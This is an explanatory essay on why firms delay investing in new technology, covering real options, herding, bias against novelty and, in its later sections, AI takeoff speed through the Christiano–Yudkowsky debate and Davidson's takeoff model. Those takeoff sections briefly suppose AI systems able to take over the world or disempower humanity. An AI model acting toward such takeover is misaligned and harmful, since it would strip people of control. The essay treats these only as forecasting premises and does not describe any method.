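A firm can be right to delay an investment even when the expected return exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in a book on how firms time their investments, stress that firms usually cannot get their money back and can often wait for better information. Investing gives up the option to wait, which can be worth more than the project's expected profit.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 30% chance of returning $4 billion and a 70% chance of returning nothing. A firm could invest now, or wait a year while a rival tries and invest only if the rival succeeds. Arriving late would cut its return to $3 billion. The firm might also be able to pay for a small pilot that shows whether the full project would work.

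| Choice | Calculation ($ billion) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 0.3 × 4 − 1 | $0.2 billion |
| Wait for the rival's result | 0.3 × (3 − 1) | $0.6 billion |
| Run a conclusive pilot for $0.1 billion | 0.3 × (4 − 1) − 0.1 | $0.8 billion |

Waiting costs the firm $1 billion of return in the 30% of cases where the project works, or $0.3 billion on average. It saves the $1 billion investment in the other 70%, or $0.7 billion on average. The firm should therefore wait unless the rival's head start would cut its return by more than half, to below about $1.67 billion. At that return, waiting has an expected profit of 0.3 × (1.67 − 1) = $0.2 billion, the same as investing now.

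If the late return stays at $3 billion, the firm should go first only if it thinks the chance of success is above 50%, while the simple rule would require just 25%. At 50%, the expected return is $2 billion, twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modeled a project whose costs and benefits fluctuate over time, and also found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. The exact match depends on the numbers in the example, but both calculations show that a sensible firm can turn down a project it expects to be profitable.

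Falling chip prices are another reason to wait, even if no rival tries anything. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, a $1 billion project that consists entirely of computing would cost $0.67 billion a year later. Even if the return fell to $3 billion and the investor learned nothing, the project would then be worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.67, or about $0.23 billion, slightly more than if the investor funded it now.

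### When everyone waits

The example assumes that the rival goes first. If the rival is also waiting, neither firm learns anything.

Suppose the two firms are identical, neither can count on the other to move, and each year of delay reduces the value of the project by a tenth. If both were certain to invest, either would do better to wait and watch. If neither ever would, either would do better to invest and avoid the delay. The balance is a small chance q that each firm invests in a given year, at which investing and waiting are worth the same:

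0.2 = 0.9 × (0.6q + 0.2 × (1 − q))

This gives q ≈ 5.6%. It would take about six years for the chance that at least one firm had invested to pass 50%. More firms make the delay longer, because each has more rivals to wait for. With ten firms, and the late return still at $3 billion, it would take about eleven years.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, analysed a more general version in which firms learn from one another's decisions rather than from the results. Firms are more likely to find opportunities when conditions are good, so a firm that has found one watches whether others invest. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes, *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, the delay cancels out everything the firms could have gained by watching. The same happens in the two-firm example, where each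 firm expects $0.2 billion, the same as if it could not see the other.

Chamley and Gale find that when there are a great many firms, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. Once a noticeable share of firms has invested, the rest can work out whether conditions are good. If firms can also react very quickly, they almost never invest in bad conditions but sometimes fail to invest in good ones. Private investment in generative AI after 2022 looks like such a surge, but ChatGPT gave investors direct evidence of demand, so they did not have to infer it from other investors' behavior.

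Fear of losing the market to a rival gives firms a reason to invest sooner. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, modelled two firms in which the first to invest gains a larger market share and the second gains free information. The firms either race to invest or try to outwait each other, depending on which advantage is greater. Mason and Weeds (2003) found that the threat of being beaten can remove the value of waiting entirely. According to *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, the best time to invest can lie anywhere between the project's break-even point and the much later date that suits a firm without competitors, depending on how much the firm fears its rivals.

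This helps explain why Microsoft turned OpenAI down in 2018 but invested in 2019, after its engineers had struggled to copy a Google model. Google's lead reduced what Microsoft could expect to earn if it entered late. The value of waiting explains much less about the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. A graphics card cost a few hundred dollars and a team with a bad result would have lost little but time, so teams had hardly any investment to protect.

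A firm can often start with part of a project instead of funding all of it or none. In the model in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016), the firm that moves first does best to build a small part of its capacity and decide on the rest later. The pilot in the table works similarly, and it beats waiting as long as it costs less than $0.3 billion. But its result has to be conclusive. If the pilot failed in half of the cases where the full project would have worked, and the firm took that failure as final, the pilot would be worth only $0.35 billion. Small neural networks were pilots of this kind, and their failures misled researchers about large ones.

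### Unknown odds

Everything so far depends on the 30%, but for an unfamiliar technology there may be no way to justify such a number. This uncertainty about the odds is called ambiguity. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a bag with 100 balls in an unknown mix, although they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second bag. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites research showing that people value prospects less when the odds are ambiguous, and suggests that this may count against very new ideas.

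A cautious manager may judge each choice by its worst case. If the chance of success could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the $1 billion project is worth between −$0.6 billion and +$1 billion. The manager refuses it because it could be worth −$0.6 billion, even though the midpoint for the chance of success is still 30%. Waiting for a rival's result is worth $0.2 billion even in the worst case, because the firm invests only if the rival succeeds.

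A manager of this kind needs a narrower range more than a higher average. Evidence that narrowed the range from 10–50% to 26–34% would leave the middle at 30% but turn the worst case into a small profit. Scaling laws narrowed the range for a model's loss, but not for its abilities or sales, which determined the return.

The same caution can favour investing. Suppose the firm would lose $3 billion of its existing business if the technology worked and only others had it. The worst case for staying out is now a 50% chance that the technology works, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The worst case for investing is still a loss of $0.6 billion, so the cautious manager invests. An established company may therefore quickly decide to invest when a new technology starts to threaten what it already sells, even if it is no more optimistic about the technology than before. Google's response to ChatGPT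 fits this pattern, since its managers already knew what a chatbot could do.

### Herding and careers

Managers who decide on behalf of owners also have their own reputations to consider. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that such managers may copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. This wastes information but can be rational for the managers. According to the summary in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), the key assumption is that able managers' information partly reflects the same truth, while other managers' information is unrelated noise. When two managers disagree, observers therefore have reason to suspect that at least one of them is not able.

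An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all reach the same judgement about a technology, which is right 80% of the time, while the others each guess at random. No manager knows which kind they are. Two managers decide, one after the other. The table shows the probability an observer should assign to the second manager being able, once everybody knows how the technology turned out.

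| Second manager's decision | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% |
| Right, alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% |

A manager's reputation suffers much less from a mistake if others made it too, and it gains more from a success that others shared. A second manager who privately disagrees with the first is as likely to be right as wrong. Acting on that view leads to an average rating of 33%. Copying the first manager leads to 56% if observers think the decision is sincere. If they realize it is copied, they learn nothing from it and the rating stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

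Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proved that managers generally herd even when their mistakes are unrelated, correcting Scharfstein and Stein's view that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. The exception depends on a very particular starting belief about the investment.

Investors who care only about profit can also herd. Suppose a technology is as likely to succeed as to fail, each investor's private assessment is right two thirds of the time, and the first two investors decline because their assessments were unfavourable. A third investor with a favourable assessment weighs it against the two unfavourable ones, puts the chance of success at one in three and also declines. Every later investor declines too, whatever their own assessment. A hundred refusals then provide no more evidence than the first two, though they look far more convincing.

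Career risk may be larger for an employee than for a founder, who often cannot succeed without taking risks. This may be one reason the start-up AI21 Labs followed GPT-3 sooner than Google did. In *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information*, Grenadier and Wang predict a similar difference for another reason. Investment comes later when owners leave decisions to better-informed managers than it would if the owners had the same information and decided for themselves.

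But the direct evidence for herding in AI is weak. The language researchers who answered the 2022 survey overestimated support for the scaling hypothesis, so they were not rejecting it to fit in. Microsoft's executives worried that Amazon would take OpenAI's work, and did not take comfort from other companies' lack of interest. Herding is more plausible for the venture investors who passed on OpenAI before 2019, but hardly any record of their reasoning is public.

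### Returns that rivals collect or budgets overlook

A firm may be sure that a technology will be valuable and still doubt that it will receive enough of the value. In the $1 billion project, the firm breaks even only if success returns at least $3.33 billion. If imitators would reduce that return from $4 billion to $3 billion, investing first has an expected loss of $0.1 billion. A follower that also earned $3 billion could still have an expected profit of $0.6 billion, so when copying is easy, a firm can do better by waiting than by investing first.

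AI models have been easier to copy than most other expensive products, as Meta's cheap version of GPT-3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model showed. This was part of why Microsoft refused in 2018, since it would have paid for research without owning any of the results. Copying has not prevented OpenAI and Anthropic from making large sales, but those sales do not prove that the first investment in each model paid off.

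Companies can also overlook a return because they have no way to measure it. They usually judge proposals by criteria designed for their existing business, and an unfamiliar product may do badly on those but be good at something else. Google made this mistake when it judged its chatbot as a search engine, and Microsoft may have made it when it left OpenAI's video game research to the Xbox division's budget. Such criteria protect a company from enthusiasts who promise benefits that nobody can check, but they also keep it from recognizing a new kind of benefit until somebody outside the company has demonstrated it.

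### Evidence that evaluators mark down novelty

Studies of scientific research offer larger samples than the AI cases. Boudreau and colleagues worked with the administrators of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists as reviewers and randomly assigned each 15 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

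Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because reviewers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that expertise itself made them harsher. The researchers think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. If the same holds in industry, a company that asks its best specialists about a new method will hear more objections than one that asks generalists, and many of those objections will be sound.

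The study measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords, assigned by a librarian, that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), a drop about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for this drop. Among the rest, a little more novelty raised the score.

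The novelty result is less secure than the one about expertise. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the estimate relies on adjustments for topic, the author's record and features of the text. It also uses only the 689 scores for which this information was available. Without the adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, but they concede that very novel proposals might really be worse on average.

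The study found no sign that reviewers disagreed more about novel proposals. This matters because a funder may want a project with a low average return and a small chance of an enormous one. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI could make sense with a 5% chance of success. A process that averages reviewers' scores would probably have rejected it, even if every reviewer had judged its average return correctly.

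Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted citations to 661,643 research articles from 2001 for 15 years, adjusting for field, number of references and authorship. They measured novelty by whether an article cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of the articles cited such a pair. They classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

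| Outcome for highly novel papers | Compared with papers without new combinations |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited after 15 years | 57% higher odds |
| Among the 10% least cited after 15 years | 15% higher odds |
| Among the 1% most cited, counting less than 3 years | Less likely |
| Impact factor of the journal (its average citation rate) | About 17% lower |

Highly novel papers did not become more likely than other papers to be among the most cited until the fourth year after publication. Their advantage came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher, while in their own field they had no clear advantage even after 15 years. A funder that judged them after two years, or consulted only specialists in their field, would have underrated them.

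The effect is modest for any single paper. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one of the most cited, 57% higher odds raise the chance to about 1.6%. The sample also contains only work that somebody funded and a journal accepted. If reviewers do hold novel work to a higher standard, the novel papers that get through should be better than average, so their success is weaker evidence about the novel work that was rejected.

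### Whether waiting was sound

One argument for waiting is that many confident bets on technology failed, including the Great Eastern and much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, show that even rational investors can follow one another into a technology that turns out to be unproductive, causing a boom and then a crash. Few histories cover the firms that were right to stay out of such booms.

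Studying only successes can make good funding decisions look like mistakes. Suppose 100 projects cost $1 billion each and have a 10% chance of returning $4 billion. Funding them all would cost $100 billion and return about $40 billion, so a firm should decline every one. A historian who studied only the ten successes would find that $10 billion would have become $40 billion, and might blame the firm for missing them. If the chance of success had been 30%, funding all 100 would have made a profit of about $20 billion, and declining them would have been a mistake. Each success would look the same in both cases, so studying more successes can't show whether the firm was right to decline.

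The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* searched the citation histories of 450,000 articles from 1980 for papers that scientists had rarely cited for five years and then cited heavily over the next 15. Such papers were rare, which suggests that someone who ignores an unpopular idea will usually be right. Their rarity is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found a small delay across many novel papers rather than a large number of neglected masterpieces.

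Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember it as more predictable than it was, as some researchers seem to have done with GPT-3. Records from the time only partly correct for this.

The best way to tell error from prudence would be to compare the returns on all the proposals a company rejected in a given year, including those that failed elsewhere, with the returns on those it accepted. Nobody has published a list of such proposals for a large AI developer. Forecasts are the nearest substitute. Careful forecasters make mistakes in both directions, so a long series of forecasts that are nearly all too low, like those about AI since 2024, suggests a shared error. But these forecasts all concern one boom, and they would have looked too high if it had stalled.

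A company with good reasons to wait should know what evidence it is waiting for, pay for cheap tests and act soon after the evidence arrives. In 2018, Kevin Scott of Microsoft listed developments that would change his mind, and he changed it the following year. DeepMind reacted to GPT-3 about as fast as a company could. Google Brain took almost a year longer, although it had the evidence from GPT-3 without having to pay for it, so the value of waiting does not explain most of its delay.

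By the same reasoning, the vision researchers of 2010 and 2011 can be faulted for waiting, because they could have run a cheap test. The companies of the early 2000s could not, so their caution was largely excusable. A company that declined to fund the technology in 2002 may have made a good decision, even though the technology later succeeded.

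## Whether a late start ends in a jump or a steep ramp

A company that starts late has slack to use, whether or not it was right to wait. What happens to that slack is part of a longer dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a gradual takeoff in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a sudden one since at least 2008, answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated the question in an online chat.

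### Whether weaker systems attract the money first

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year, which governments and companies could hardly miss.

His main argument is that someone can always build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI a little earlier, and it would be nearly as useful. Suppose a developer could raise $1 billion to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised $500 million to train one able only to transform it, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. If so, a large amount of slack cannot last, because the profits from weaker systems attract the investment that uses it up.

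Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he doubts that its results will persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. He argues that a system can contain 95% of the necessary technology and have far less than 10% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions, and the Wright brothers did not first build a prototype that flew at a fifth of the speed. He also expects regulation to keep weaker systems from earning much. For example, an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would make little difference if approval still took years.

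The history of language models gives each of them some support. OpenAI had sold access to a very similar model for most of a year before it released ChatGPT, and few investors had reacted. As Yudkowsky would expect, a small change in the product had a much larger effect on spending than the earlier improvements in the technology. But Microsoft's board had already approved a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, largely because of BERT, a Google model far weaker than GPT-3.

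They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky pointed out that it broke the trend in Go even though it contained little new technology. Christiano replied that this happens when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led, and that even then the jump amounts to only "a few years" of progress. He expected no such jump in a field where companies had already invested heavily. In the terms used here, Go had a lot of slack because hardly anyone had spent money on it.

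Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's reasoning with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump is possible only if the company has ignored an obvious way to make money for years. Christiano explains the same way why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Evolution was not selecting for scientific or technological ability, so it left that ability undeveloped, but AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful.

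Recognition lags weaken this argument because they show that companies do miss ways to make money. Google tested a chatbot for more than two years without realizing how many people would want help with writing. But most lags in AI have lasted a few years or less, and a company that starts two years late has less to catch up on than one that starts twenty years late.

### Christiano's trillions and the spending of 2026

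In the 2021 chat, Christiano estimated annual spending at about $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He guessed that investment would reach "trillions" before AI could transform the world, and that revenue probably would too. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view, though he could imagine exceptions if some use of AI escaped regulation.

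Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026. If they carry out those plans and the 2023 estimate is right, their capital spending from 2023 to 2026 will total about $1.6 trillion. Christiano was guessing a different quantity, since this total includes warehouses and a lot of equipment for serving users. Revenue was much further from his figure, at about $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together in July. Christiano gave no date for the trillions, so the shortfall does not count against him. The amount already spent is evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation would prevent investment on this scale.

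Christiano also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. The four companies took six years to go from spending $94 billion a year to a planned $740 billion, and their spending never rose more than about 1.8-fold in one year. So far, investment has risen steeply but without such a leap.

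Christiano's forecast for Codex, then a new OpenAI model for writing code, was much too low. He thought its value might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would bring it to at most about $320 million by 2026. If only 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in July came from programming tools, those tools were already earning three times that amount. Yudkowsky made no comparable forecast. He said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much.

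### A simple model of slack

Some arithmetic shows how much slack a jump would require. Suppose developers could afford training runs S times larger than the ones they carry out. Before recognition, the compute they use and the compute they could afford both grow by a factor g each year. If a developer suddenly uses all the slack, the new run is as large as the old trend would have produced n years later, where gⁿ = S. Therefore

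years ahead = ln S ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If S is 100 and compute had been doubling every year, the run is 6.6 years ahead of trend. A lead of ten years, which AI Impacts calls substantial, would require S to be about 1,000.

The faster a field is already growing, the fewer years of growth a given amount of slack can cover. When training compute grew 1.5-fold a year, as it did before 2012, slack of 58 would have been enough for a ten-year jump. At the later rate of 4.3-fold a year, the same jump would take slack of about 2 million. Multiplying the $12 million cost of GPT-3's final training run by 2 million gives about $25 trillion, a quarter of the world's yearly output. Money alone could therefore, in principle, have produced a ten-year jump in training compute in a neglected field before 2012, but this was practically impossible by 2020.

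Developers can rarely use all their slack at once, because they have to buy chips, put up buildings and learn to run larger systems. Suppose this limits growth to a factor h each year. The gap between what they use and what they can afford then shrinks by a factor of h ÷ g each year, so

years to close the gap = ln S ÷ ln(h ÷ g)

With S = 100, g = 2 and h = 5, this takes about five years. Each of those years brings as much progress as 2.3 years at the old rate (ln 5 ÷ ln 2). The table compares this with using all the slack at once, and gives compute in multiples of the starting amount.

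| Year | Old trend | All slack used at once | Growth limited to fivefold | Lead of the limited path over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 years |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 5 | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 25 | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 125 | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 16 | 1,600 | 625 | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 3,125 | 6.6 years |

Both paths end 6.6 years ahead of the old trend. On the limited path, the lead grows by at most 1.3 years in any one year, so an observer has several chances to notice that the trend has changed.

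Record models do not appear every year, which makes the limited path look more sudden. With 27 months between records, as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, each new model would be about three years ahead of the old trend. A ten-year lead produced this way would require more than seven years without a new record while developers kept building. A developer that kept several models secret could also make progress look sudden, but only to outsiders.

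Once developers have used up the slack, growth returns to the old rate, unless recognition also makes the affordable limit grow faster. Language models seem to have gone through a similar catch-up before 2020. If their training compute grew at least tenfold a year for three years while the affordable limit grew fivefold a year, developers used up at least eightfold slack (2 × 2 × 2). An eightfold jump would have equaled only 1.3 years of growth at the fivefold rate.

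### What a longer lag changes

A longer lag creates more slack only if the compute that developers could afford grows faster than the compute in use, for example because technology companies' profits rise while their research budgets do not. If both grow at the same rate, S stays the same however long developers wait.

If the limit grows by a factor k each year and actual use by a smaller factor g, slack after T years is

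S = (k ÷ g)ᵀ

multiplied by whatever slack there was at the start. The table assumes none at the start, with k = 3 and g = 2. In the last column, the limit keeps growing threefold a year after recognition, while building holds growth in use to fivefold.

| Length of lag | Slack (S) | Lead if used at once | Years to close the gap when building limits growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 | 2.9 years | 4.0 |
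| 10 years | 58 | 5.8 years | 7.9 |
| 15 years | 440 | 8.8 years | 11.9 |
| 20 years | 3,300 | 11.7 years | 15.9 |

On these assumptions, a lag must last about 17 years to build up enough slack for a ten-year jump. Most lags in AI were far shorter. When the speed of construction limits growth, a longer lag makes the ramp longer, but its steepness depends on how fast developers can build. A longer lag would make the ramp steeper only if the larger reward persuaded developers to pay for faster construction, as the American government did for the atomic bomb. AI companies have had limited ability to do this since 2022 because the supply of chip packaging, memory and data centres takes years to expand.

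If progress stops completely during a lag, the first run afterwards can be many times larger than the last run before the lag and still score zero on the years-of-progress measure, because it only catches up with the old trend.

The model treats all compute as equally useful and leaves out new methods. It also takes the date of recognition as given. A more detailed model is meant to connect that date to what AI can do.

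### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The model estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they tried.

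Progress in the model depends on effective compute:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that 20% automation would take a ten-thousandth of that. He thought the gap between the two could plausibly be anywhere from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million.

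Investment grows at roughly its historical pace until AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, though one footnote in the report puts the threshold at 3%. Davidson calls this moment "wake up". Automating 6% of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year, since the world's workers earn about $50 trillion. The model then makes three changes:

- The labour and equipment that people put into hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%.
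- The labour that people put into research on algorithms grows 25% a year instead of 20%.
- Developers quickly increase the share of the world's AI chips that they use for the largest training run, until the share reaches a cap.

The report says this share rises about threefold a year, but it also gives a growth rate of 72%, which is about twofold by its own definition. Meanwhile, total spending on chips doubles about every three years.

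This resembles the slack model. If only human investment counts, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while developers are taking over more of the existing chips, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. If developers can increase their share of the chips tenfold, the faster phase lasts about three years. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap then takes about eight years, compared with ten if they had no chips left to take over. Crossing a 100-fold gap takes about three years, compared with five.

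A late wake-up speeds up takeoff in the model because it leaves more unused chips for the period when AI is becoming most valuable. If investors wake up early, developers use those chips on weaker systems. According to Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a rapid increase in the share of chips used for AI is central to takeoffs that last less than a year.

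Automation then speeds up takeoff further. Davidson guesses that AI would make AI research 1.3 times as fast once it had automated 20% of the work, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. With his best guesses for all the inputs, automation shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. In 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median takeoff time was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A separate *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.

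All of these simulations assume that capability improves continuously as inputs grow, so even the takeoffs that last less than a year are ramps. Davidson put about a 6% chance on a jump of more than ten years as AI passes through the human range, and about a 15% chance on a takeoff lasting less than a year even without a jump. A very steep ramp could be as bad as a jump for anybody who needs time to prepare.

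### How far to trust the wake-up threshold

The model does not explain why investors would wake up at 6%. Open Philanthropy's report acknowledges that it leaves out the incentives to invest and uses "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up. Firms in the model never wait for a rival's results or worry that competitors will copy their work. The model can therefore show what follows from an early or late wake-up, but it does not provide evidence about how long recognition takes. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates the best level of investment, but it assumes a planner who already knows what AI will be able to do.

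In practice, investors seem to have woken up well below the threshold. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. That same year, investment in generative AI grew about sevenfold, and the capital spending of the largest technology companies began to grow by 72% a year. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months, whereas Davidson assumed world spending on AI chips would double every three years even after wake-up. The companies' totals include other equipment, but the difference is too large to be explained by that alone. If the rest of the model is right, this early, strong response should leave less room for a very fast takeoff.

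A critic who examined the model's code found another problem with the threshold. The code calculates the compute needed for 5% or 10% automation from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. If the hardest tasks turned out to need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, and the estimate for 20% stayed the same, the code would lower the requirement for 5% automation about twelvefold. Wake-up would then arrive about two and a half years earlier, even though nothing about the easy tasks had changed, only because of how the code draws the curve.

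A 2025 update to the model's inputs changed the forecast much more. It raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's measurements. It also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on that basis lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². Together, the changes moved full automation from about 2040 to about 2030, with a central scenario of 2028. In that scenario, most of society recognizes AI's potential in 2026, and AI goes from automating 20% of research tasks to all of them in about two years.

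The measured growth rates are better evidence than the 2.5%, which is a judgment based on a few tests of research skills. They also make a jump from slack less likely. Using up a hundredfold slack at once would have equaled five years of progress at the original growth rate, but it equals less than two years at 12-fold a year. The update predicts a much earlier takeoff, with less of its speed coming from a late start.

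### When a ramp in spending can still produce a jump

Spending can rise gradually and still lead to a sudden change in what AI does. For example, a developer can redirect existing chips, which avoids most of the construction delay. In 2023 Davidson thought the largest training run could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold by using more of the world's AI chips, but that this potential growth would fall to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. The table converts these factors into years of progress, assuming training compute otherwise grows 4.5-fold a year.

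| Increase from redirected chips | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 3.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.6 |
| 10,000-fold | 6.1 |

Even the largest increase falls short of ten years, and no company could achieve it alone, because other companies own most of the chips and are using them. OpenAI spent an estimated $6 billion to $7 billion on computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. Spending the whole budget on that run would have made it about 15 to 18 times larger, a lead of less than two years. OpenAI would have had no chips left for experiments or customers, and chips in different places may be hard to combine for a single run.

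A change of method that needs little compute is a more plausible source of a jump, because developers can apply it to models they already have. Worked examples in the prompt roughly tripled PaLM's score on school mathematics problems, and reasoning training needed little enough compute for rivals to copy it within months. But even reasoning training put the best models at most about two years ahead of the earlier trend, so such a method can produce a sudden gain that is still far less than ten years of progress.

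Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how large such changes can get. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that works only after somebody tells its builders about a particular training technique. Christiano agrees that this often happens in individual projects but doubts that it happens at the leading laboratories, because he thinks they have already found the easy improvements. The reasoning prompts of 2022 are evidence against him, since a leading laboratory had missed an easy improvement to its own models. But the laboratory published it within a couple of years of building models large enough to benefit, so the unused capability had little time to grow.

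The remaining possibility is that AI improves steadily but becomes useful only above a threshold. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each generation is 0.1% smaller than the last, the reaction dies out. If each is 0.1% larger, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. A small difference in design can therefore determine whether the reactor produces no energy or an enormous amount. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power for a similar reason.

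A less extreme threshold could arise in ordinary work. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a mistake in any step ruins the result, and an AI system's error rate halves every year.

| Year | Chance of a mistake in each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% |

The error rate falls at a steady pace, but a customer who needs the system to succeed at least half the time has no use for it until year 5. If many customers have the same requirement, demand could appear within a year. Researchers who tracked the error rate could predict this jump, but it would surprise investors who looked only at sales. Demand would usually grow more gradually than in this example, because real systems can often detect and correct their mistakes and customers differ in the success rate they need.

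Thresholds also affect how much slack remains when investors react. If weaker systems earn nothing, they attract no money, and developers still have most of their slack when a useful system appears. Yudkowsky's argument about boardrooms depends on a threshold of this kind. AI programs that write text and code were worth paying for long before they could replace a worker, which is probably one reason investment has risen gradually.

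Even a very capable system may take a long time to change the economy. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could automate 20% of tasks and AI that could automate all of them, but about ten years for companies to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. He thought workers would resist being replaced and people would be slow to hand over important decisions. But developers might also keep their best systems for their own research and release them only when they far surpassed people. Davidson put about a 15% chance on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. In that case, the economic impact that sets off wake-up in his model would come too late to serve as a warning.
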